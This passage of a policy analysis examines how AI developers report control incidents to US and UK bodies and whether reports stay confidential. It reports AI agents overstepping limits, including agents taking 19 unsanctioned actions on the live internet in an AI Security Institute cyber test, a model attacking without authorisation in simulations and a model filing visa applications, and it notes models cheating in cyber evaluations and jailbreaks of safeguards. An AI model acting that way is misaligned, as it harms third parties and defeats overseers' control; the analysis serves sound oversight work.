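However, the agent must have acted without instruction from its operator or an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides a command on a web page and an agent obeys it. The agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so they would not class it as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition excludes most jailbreaks for the same reason, even though they are among the most useful things developers could pool.

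It is less clear what counts as a near miss, because the definition could cover a great many events in a company that runs agents all day. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave more work on severity scoring for later. One developer may therefore report events that another considers routine, and an analyst would have to separate out those events before comparing the two developers' reports.

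National Law Review summarises the three reporting practices:

- Practice 8 asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. They should give the affected organisations' responders a timeline and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as evaluation and infrastructure providers.
- Practice 9 asks them to make any reports that the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and then to tell CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily about control incidents and near misses. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which systems it broke into.
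- Practice 10 asks them to inform the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the timing as "as early as feasible", where disclosure is appropriate.

None of the published summaries mentions a promise of anonymity. Frances Green and Ann Parks of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, who wrote the National Law Review article, would have had good reason to tell companies about such a promise if they had found one. They do warn that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Most likely, then, CAISI and the NSA will receive reports with the developer's name attached and have made no specific commitment to hide it.

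The summaries also mention no plan for CAISSI or the NSA to analyse the reports together and send the results back to developers. Developers are supposed to spread the lessons themselves under practices 8 and 10. According to the Russian-language *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the agencies want developers to publish the measures they took and any experience that could help others in the industry. This could work well for incidents the public already knows about, but a developer has little to gain from publishing an embarrassing near miss that nobody else has noticed.

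If all four of Irregular's customers had reported the summer's incidents to CAISSI as soon as they heard from the firm, CAISSI's staff could probably have traced the cases to one contractor by early August, more than a month before the public learned about Google's cases on 18 September. But none of the practices in these summaries would have called for CAISSI to warn other companies that used outside testers, or to tell them what to check.

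Green and Parks expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That gives companies a reason to report, because ignoring government advice could look careless after a serious incident. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that litigants demand from each other.

### NIST's plans for exchanging lessons

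NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. NIST held the workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, lists aviation among the high-stakes industries with reporting systems to learn from. It also notes that the comparison is difficult because an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on the data, the other components and the setting in which it operates. Two developers whose agents both misbehaved therefore have less in common than two airlines flying the same aircraft into the same airport.

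Participants wanted common formats for incident reports, consistent terms for classifying incidents and coordinated ways of sharing information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed how hard it is to investigate an incident afterwards, because an AI system may behave differently when someone repeats a test. A report that contains only a developer's conclusions would therefore be hard for others to check. The October guidance recommends that developers preserve logs and the model itself where an investigation needs them, so the material for a detailed report should exist.

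NIST plans to set up a "community of interest" where organisations can exchange lessons about AI incidents and help shape future guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also planned Task Group 8, a smaller group within its AI consortium for organisations that build and test highly capable agents to discuss incident response. The group's members later commented on a draft of the October guidance.

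The closest thing in aviation to NIST's groups is InfoShare, which is closed to outsiders and gives ASIAS analysts leads to follow in the pooled data. It is unclear whether companies will be able to speak in confidence in NIST's groups, and there is not yet a pool of data that analysts could search for the same problem at other companies. For now, the groups are better suited to discussing good practice than to uncovering incidents.

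### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House demanded reports from AI companies while NIST was asking for voluntary ones. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. In its first action, after the disclosure of the visa applications that an Anthropic model had filed, the force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" involving their products (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 13 October 2026).

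The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not back the warning with a new law. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, where the White House said participants discussed no new laws or rules. The demand seems to rest on political pressure, which can still be strong for companies that want government contracts or fear regulation.

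The charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. In the meantime Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of the force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system for developers. According to Stan, the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would therefore cover material that the definition of a control incident mostly excludes.

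It is unclear whether Michael's system will replace CAISSI's channel, use CAISSI's staff to analyse the reports it receives, or remain separate. If the two remain separate, a developer might report the same event to the force, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA, and an analyst would have to recognise that the four reports described one event.

The two approaches also give developers conflicting signals. The FAA won airlines' cooperation by largely giving up punishment, whereas the force's leaders have threatened companies that report late. The threat may speed up reports of incidents that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, but it could encourage developers to stay silent about near misses that only they know about, particularly if they have already waited too long.

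The White House Accord puts less emphasis on reporting to the government. Trump signed it with AI company leaders at the end of September and has called it "morally binding". According to iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls to track what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

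Company representatives have since met US officials to discuss the next steps. They committed to having the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee is to judge whether companies are keeping to the Accord. iDNES.cz mentions no commitment by the companies to share incident data with each other.

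If two or three developers hire the same auditing firm, however, its staff may see the same failure at more than one company, as Irregular did. The firm would probably owe each client confidentiality, so it could warn the others only if its contracts allowed it.

### How much of an intermediary's job the government does

The US government has made most of its progress on receiving data. The testing agreements, the October guidance and Michael's planned system could together bring in evaluation results and reports of control incidents, near misses and jailbreaks. But the government has not published a set of terms for who may see the data and for what purpose. ASIAS settled such terms in its agreements with airlines before they shared any records.

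No agency appears to be responsible for removing developers' identities from reports. CAISSI would need to know who sent each report to ask questions and spot duplicates, as MITRE does. But MITRE keeps the raw data outside the government, while developers that follow the October guidance send their reports directly to two government agencies.

In return, developers get general guidance and discussions through NIST. They don't get benchmarks like those in ASIAS, so a developer can't find out whether its agents break their limits more often than other companies' agents do.

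More incident reports alone would not fill this gap, because calculating a rate also requires the total number of runs. ASIAS can calculate a rate because it has counts of both flights and alerts. Anthropic's incident count is meaningful only because Anthropic also published its total number of runs. Without such totals, the developer that searches its records most carefully will appear to have the most dangerous agents. The summaries of the October guidance mention no request for totals.

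The center could try to fix this through the testing agreements, since it has already renegotiated two of them. It could ask for the number of runs, permission to use each developer's results in a joint analysis, and clear limits on who sees those results. It would have to persuade each company separately and negotiate new agreements with those that have none. If a company refused, the center could do nothing about it.

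## What can the UK AI Security Institute collect from developers?

AISI depends on developers' goodwill as much as its American counterpart does, but its founders considered making it an intermediary from the start. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), developers had no clear way to tell the government about their systems, while competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The new institute "could act as a trusted intermediary". AISI has since gained close access to several companies' models, but none of its published agreements explains how it might pass one developer's information to another.

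### Mandate, money and powers

The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and helping companies, governments, researchers and the public exchange information voluntarily. The government said the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The government also considered a process through which companies could disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety.

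AISI is part of a government department, so freedom-of-information law applies to it and ministers can change its priorities without new legislation. In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, just as they announced a deal with Anthropic. Meyer (2025) covered both in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. AISI's work seems to have changed less than that headline suggests, since it still studies how people might lose control of AI and how chatbots affect their users. It now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

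AISI has much more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. The UK government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The British figure probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its testing team is the largest at any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). AISI therefore already employs the kind of analysts a pool of incident reports would need, people who understand the systems involved.

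The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand anything from a developer. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

### What the agreements contain

AISI's parent department has signed memoranda with three developers, each more specific than the last. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, AISI and Anthropic "continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. The memorandum does not specify what information Anthropic will supply.

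The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which OpenAI signed in July 2025, says the company's work with AISI "may include" a "new technical information sharing programme". That wording does not commit OpenAI to sharing anything. The government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, went further and announced that OpenAI would share more technical information with AISI, but the memorandum is the better guide to what OpenAI accepted.

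In December, Google DeepMind accepted the most detailed terms. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do and how they affect the world. The topics include signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. AISI also gets "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The arrangement lasts 36 months.

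Under a separate research agreement that came out the same day, Google DeepMind (2025) offered to share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the sharing to go both ways and lead to joint publications. The first topics are AI's economic effects and the monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The agreement covers research between two partners, so it does not obviously permit AISI to combine Google DeepMind's data with a rival's.

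All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They also allow for binding agreements, so confidentiality terms may exist in unpublished contracts. Google DeepMind's memorandum requires both sides to obey data protection law, but it has no clause on trade secrets and, unlike the airlines' agreements with MITRE, doesn't specify who else may see what the company shares.

Microsoft became a partner of the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It calls for "two-way collaboration" between governments and developers but doesn't list what either side will share. AISI also partners with ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI.

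*Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the AI Security Institute's posts, shows no partnership with Meta, xAI or Amazon. AISI can test any model that a company releases for download, but it would need the company's help to get access to an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. Like the American center, it therefore has no announced way to get Meta's records of the incident in Irregular's tests.

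### What developers hand over

Developers mostly give AISI access to models rather than records. Its testers can send inputs to a model and study the answers, sometimes before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. They often can't fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples they choose. AISI warns that its results may understate what models can do, partly because an attacker who could fine-tune a model might get it to do more than AISI did.

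Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further for tests of safeguards, supplying "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points instead of guessing. By July 2026 AISI was also testing the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own AI systems.

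Developers have trusted AISI with some of their most sensitive models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

However, The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained and created. If one company's agents break their limits more often than another's, AISI can measure the difference but may not be able to trace it to a choice made in training. Other developers would want to know about that choice so they could avoid the same problem.

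The memoranda also contain no arrangement for reporting incidents or near misses. AISI can see an agent's failures in its own tests, but it may never learn of similar failures inside a company. The US agencies have gone further by asking developers for such reports in their October guidance.

### Running the same tests on everyone's models

AISI can partly make up for the missing records by producing its own evidence. It can give several companies' models the same task under the same conditions, usually ten times each, and compare the scores without the translation that MITRE's crew reports need.

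The UK AI Security Institute published the broadest results of its testing in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on two years of tests covering more than 30 systems and presents combined results without labelling individual models or companies. Until then, the institute had mainly shared its findings within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

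In one comparison, AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests, in this case about misusing biology. The experts needed 10 minutes on the first system, using a publicly known method. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new method. Readers learn that safeguards can become much stronger in six months, but they aren't told which company built either system.

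The report also contains a finding that a developer could not easily have reached from its own models. AISI compared models' general ability with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship. Ability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A developer therefore can't count on its next model being better at resisting attacks just because it is more capable.

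The anonymous format has drawbacks. Many of the charts track the best result so far, so weaker models don't appear. Unlike an airline using ASIAS, a developer reading the report can't find its own position. The charts also plot results by release date, which could help an informed reader guess which model was which.

AISI said it would publish regular editions, but its list of posts showed no second edition by 25 November 2026. Most of its recent reports on individual tests name the model. In September, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Customers and other governments can act on such findings, but a company that wants to learn from its mistakes in private may not want them published.

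### The 122 test runs

AISI's most detailed public comparison came from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers an experiment comparing a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an agent tries to complete a hacking task.

The team tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

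| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI published the number of runs for both models, so readers can calculate rates. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 and 3 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers' separate incident reports rarely allow such a comparison because each company runs different tests.

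The difference between the two models is still uncertain. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The runs were not independent, because later agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. This error doesn't explain all the violations, because agents sometimes crossed their limits even when they had the right instructions.

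In AISI's tests, about one run in 12 across all seven models involved an unsanctioned action. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its own simulations. These rates can't show whose agents were more dangerous, because the two organisations ran different tests and may have counted different things. An intermediary would need one definition of an incident and a record of the test conditions before it could combine their figures.

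AISI also didn't have to wait for either developer to report anything, because it ran the tests and held the logs. When its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, it could review all 122 runs. The public report included advice for other testers, such as watching agents during a run and allowing internet access only with good reason.

### Who learns about a finding

The developer whose model AISI tested usually learns the most. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. His team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI could use the details to fix the safeguards, but publishing them would have helped attackers.

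Other parts of the British government also see AISI's work. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform its dealings with national security partners, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. The factsheet mentions no limit on what these agencies may see. A developer that reports a serious weakness to AISI should probably expect security officials to hear about it.

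AISI said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it would publish some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests.

It is less clear what one developer learns from AISI's work on another. AISI makes some lessons public. In February 2026 it described an automated way to produce jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. It has also published early lessons from testing several companies' internal monitors. But The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

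Like the American center, AISI could take a jailbreak that worked on one company's model and test it on other companies' models without revealing where it came from. It may already do this, but it has not published a procedure or a commitment to warn other developers within a set time.

AISI does some of an intermediary's job for its own test results. It gets access under agreements whose full terms are unknown, has removed companies' names from at least one large set of results, and shares lessons with developers. Handling companies' internal records would be harder, because AISI would need to judge which details could identify the source and could not rerun an incident as easily as one of its own tests.

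### Sharing with institutes abroad

Information that a developer gives AISI may also be useful to other governments. When the UK government founded the institute, it planned to share test results with countries where the models would be used, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". It did not define those conditions.

The closest partnership is with the United States. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and "share model access", according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also mentions information-sharing and staff exchanges. The institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model later in 2024, and of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

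A later agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, continues the partnership. Its clause on the institutes covers better measurement, understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges, but doesn't mention developers' confidential data.

Anthropic and OpenAI work with both institutes, so this sharing may make little difference to them for ordinary test results. But a US developer might hesitate to report an old near miss to AISI if American officials could learn of it that way, because the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have threatened AI companies that report problems late. Nothing published shows that AISI would pass on such an incident report, but there is also no public promise that it wouldn't.

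Britain made a similar agreement with Australia on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, compare testing methods and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings. Staff exchanges are also possible, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

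The Australian overview neither allows nor forbids the transfer of a developer's confidential data. Much of what the institutes want to exchange, such as test designs and general findings, need not identify any company. A jailbreak that works on a US model used in Australia is a harder case. The Australian institute would have good reason to want the details, while the developer might want to fix the problem before more people knew about it. Staff exchanges make it harder to keep confidential information within one institute, because people take what they know with them.

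Anthropic can also deal with Australia directly. Under a memorandum the Australian Government (2026) published in April, the company plans technical exchanges with Australian safety and security bodies, including the new institute. This gives Anthropic a say in what it tells Australian officials, but no control over what AISI tells them. To get that control, a developer would need a term in its contract with AISI requiring its consent before AISI sent any identifiable information abroad.

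## Would a developer's report stay confidential and unpunished?

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent on a practice network. Someone has left an internet connection open, and the practice target happens to have the same name as a real water company. The agent works out that it could reach the real company's server, notes this in its written reasoning and stops. Under the US agencies' October guidance, this would probably count as a near miss. In its report, the developer names the model, describes a gap in its monitoring and admits that an engineer had warned about the connection two weeks earlier. It sends the report to CAISSI and the NSA, with a copy to AISI.

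The developer also keeps a copy, which is often the easier one to get.

| Who wants the report | From the government | From the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public or a journalist | Can request it, subject to exemptions | Has no general right to it |
| Someone suing the developer | Can request it like anyone else | Can demand it during the lawsuit |
| Congress or Parliament | Can press for it despite the exemptions | Can summon it through a committee |
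| Another regulator | May receive it from the agency that holds it | Can demand it if it has investigative powers |

### Requests to US agencies

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The agency can refuse if one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the government.

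The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. Since 1974, courts had generally required that disclosure be likely to cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether information could qualify without that assurance.

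The near-miss report would have a good chance of qualifying, since developers rarely publish such events. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that INPO, the nuclear power industry's own safety body, had voluntarily given it on condition that they stay private. That ruling would also help, because INPO used the reports to share lessons among competing or neighbouring plant operators, which makes them much like the material an AI pool would hold.

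A written promise of confidentiality from CAISSI could strengthen the developer's position, but CAISSI does not appear to have made one. Following the guidance's advice to inform the public could weaken that position, because facts the developer has published are no longer confidential.

The admission about the engineer is harder to protect. In a 2023 case about execution drugs, the same appeals court held that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A requester could argue that an ignored warning concerns safety rather than commerce. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. The requester might receive a report with the model's name and the monitoring details blacked out but the engineer's warning legible.

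Exemption 3 is more reliable, but it applies only where Congress has passed a separate statute protecting the information. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of material to withhold. Statutes passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June included such a clause. It would have required officials to withhold, "without discretion", certain information that companies gave to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission, and it cited the exemption by number. It would not have covered reports to CAISSI.

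One existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, might keep a developer's report confidential. It lets a federal laboratory sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory must then keep confidential any commercial information it obtains from the company through the joint work. It can also protect the results from disclosure for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. Courts have accepted the statute as grounds for withholding records under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act.

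The center's unpublished testing agreements might be of this type. Even if they are, a report the developer sends under the October guidance could fall outside the joint research. The statute also borrows Exemption 4's definition of confidential commercial information, so it wouldn't settle the dispute about the engineer's warning.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers roughly the same commercial material as Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency usually can't choose to publish it. However, other laws can authorise disclosure. The Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, so a developer would have to use general administrative law to challenge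 an agency's decision to release its report.

The NSA's copy of a report may be better protected from disclosure than CAISSI's. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and courts have interpreted it broadly. But this protection would not help much if CAISSI had to release the same report.

### Could Protected Critical Infrastructure Information cover AI?

Congress has already written stronger rules for reports about essential services. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme (PCII), which CISA runs. A company submits information voluntarily with a statement that it expects protection, and CISA checks whether the information qualifies. Protection has these effects:

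- Federal agencies can't release the information under FOIA, and state and local governments can't release it under their own public-records laws.
- Government bodies and private parties can't use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent, provided that the company submitted it in good faith.
- Federal officials can use or disclose it only for purposes the Act allows, with exceptions for criminal cases and Congress.
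- An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can face a fine, prison or dismissal.

CISA can still issue warnings based on the information if it protects the source. Congress has already authorised this role, which is close to that of a trusted intermediary.

It would be hard for many AI reports to qualify, because the information must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of systems that support it. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. There is a reasonable case that the hypothetical report qualifies, because the agent could have reached a water company. The case would be much weaker if the open connection had led only to a small online shop.

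*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report proposing that the government treat AI itself as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Designation would make it easier to argue that a developer's own systems qualify, but it isn't strictly necessary, because the Act defines critical infrastructure by its importance and not by an official list of sectors.

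A developer would also have to submit the report through CISA's programme. A copy sent directly to CAISSI under the October guidance would not be protected just because CISA had a copy too. The Act leaves people free to obtain the same facts independently, for example from the developer's logs.

### Requests to AISI

AISI has to answer requests under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, normally within 20 working days. Four sections of the Act matter most:

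| Section | What it covers | Must AISI weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from, or relating to, listed security bodies | No |
| 24 | Information that AISI must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else, where disclosure would be a breach of confidence they could sue over | Not under the Act, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence |
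| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would or would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 fits the report best. The developer would need to show that the information was not already public and that AISI received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence. Writing "confidential" on the first page helps but isn't enough on its own. Unlike the main US exemption, section 41 isn't limited to commercial information, so it could cover the engineer's warning. A requester would argue that the public interest in learning about an ignored danger to a water company justifies breaking the confidence.

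AISI could use Section 43 to withhold the model's name and the details of the monitoring gap, but it would have to show a real risk of commercial harm and weigh that against the value of disclosure. The argument for withholding them becomes weaker once the developer has released the model and fixed the gap.

Section 24 could justify withholding details that would help someone attack the water company. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption, although the requester can appeal against it. Section 23 is stronger but narrower. AISI isn't on its list of security bodies, but GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so AISI could probably withhold its correspondence with the centre about the near miss. Forwarding the developer's original report to the centre would not necessarily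 make that report exempt under section 23.

A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. AISI can agree to resist disclosure, but it can't promise a developer that it will succeed.

### Lawsuits and legislators

A near miss may not give anyone grounds to sue, but the report could become evidence after a later accident. If another of the developer's agents damages a real water company's systems, the company's lawyers will want to show that the developer already knew about open connections. In a US lawsuit they can ask for the report during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. FOIA's exemptions don't protect the developer's own files. A judge can limit who sees a sensitive document, but will often let the other side's lawyers use it. English courts have a process similar to discovery.

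Independent external auditors may hold a private copy of the report too, and a plaintiff could try to get it from them. National Law Review notes that the October guidance also recommends using such auditors.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send safety analyses to a listed patient safety organisation. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses or use them in court, but they can still get the patient's medical records and question witnesses. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report while leaving the developer's original logs available. That would go further than the PCII programme, which doesn't stop a plaintiff from getting information independently.

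Legislators can demand documents themselves. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a congressional committee can subpoena the developer directly. In Britain, a Commons committee can call for a company's papers, and the whole House can order ministers to produce documents. In 2018, a Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from a litigant visiting London and published them despite a California court order sealing them.

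### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating AI developers when CAISSI and the NSA asked for their reports. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks.

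The FTC can demand documents and bring cases over unfair or deceptive business practices. The hypothetical report could interest the agency if the developer had advertised its tests as sealed off from the internet. A first violation of the general ban on such practices usually doesn't lead to a fine, but the company may have to accept an order that puts its practices under supervision for up to 20 years. Breaching the order can bring heavy penalties.

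If the FTC obtained the report in an investigation, the FTC Act would protect that copy from public records requests. Congress has therefore given companies clearer protection from disclosure when they answer an FTC investigation than when they volunteer the same report to CAISI.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, Stan reports. That gives him influence over both the investigation and the force's new reporting system for developers. The force also plans an enforcement and consumer protection committee that includes the FTC and the Justice Department, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. No published rule stops investigators from seeing voluntary reports, and a developer's lawyer would probably assume that they could, although none of this proves that they will.

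The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance measures. That guidance could include rewards for developers that report problems, but the memorandum that set up the group doesn't commit the department to this.

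Prosecutors may find it hard to build a case from actions an AI agent took without being told to. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports disagreement over whether to use that law, FTC rules or new legislation against developers. This uncertainty could itself discourage reporting, since a company can't easily estimate the risk of admitting a mistake.

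In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They explain why one system rarely works for both learning from incidents and punishing companies. A voluntary system that sends reports directly to a regulator will fail if companies fear fines, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. On that reasoning, the FTC could investigate complaints and known accidents while another body received confidential reports. The Super Intelligence Force's present arrangements don't separate these roles.

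### The offer of leniency in November

In October the task force's leaders emphasised punishment. Vice chair Scott Kupor pointed to existing product-liability law and wanted government officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Five days later, Jay Clayton spoke about hacks of government or private websites and told AI companies that "if your product does that, you are responsible". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* also reports that the task force was considering compulsory reports.

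At a closed White House meeting on 12 November, which Ferguson attended, the force instead recommended that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Semafor first reported on the meeting. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, Bloomberg then described the recommendation, citing an unnamed administration official. The official said that agencies' standards for acting against companies might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

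Accounts differ on which companies would benefit from the recommended legal relief. Bloomberg's story presents the recommendation as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says it protects companies when AI attackers overwhelm their defences. The Reuters report carried in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* supports Geller's version. According to Reuters, officials discussed legal relief for providers of critical infrastructure and, separately, reporting standards for AI developers.

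If Geller is right, the water company could admit that an AI agent had broken into its systems without fearing a federal regulator, but the agent's developer might get no protection. A developer would benefit only when it was itself attacked. Until the force publishes the recommendation's exact terms, a careful developer should not rely on it for a control incident or a near miss.

### What the recommendation can and cannot bind

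A task force's recommendation can't change the law. Each agency would have to adopt the policy, perhaps by publishing criteria for when it will not bring a case. The president's backing makes this more likely, and Ferguson could press for it at the FTC. But an agency can usually withdraw such a policy, and courts are reluctant to hold the government to informal promises. A formal regulation, like the FAA's rule on airline flight data, would give companies a firmer basis for reporting.

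The 12 months are also shorter than the five years the government generally has to seek a civil penalty. Unless an agency gives a lasting promise not to act, a report made in the first month of the scheme could lead to a case after the scheme ends.

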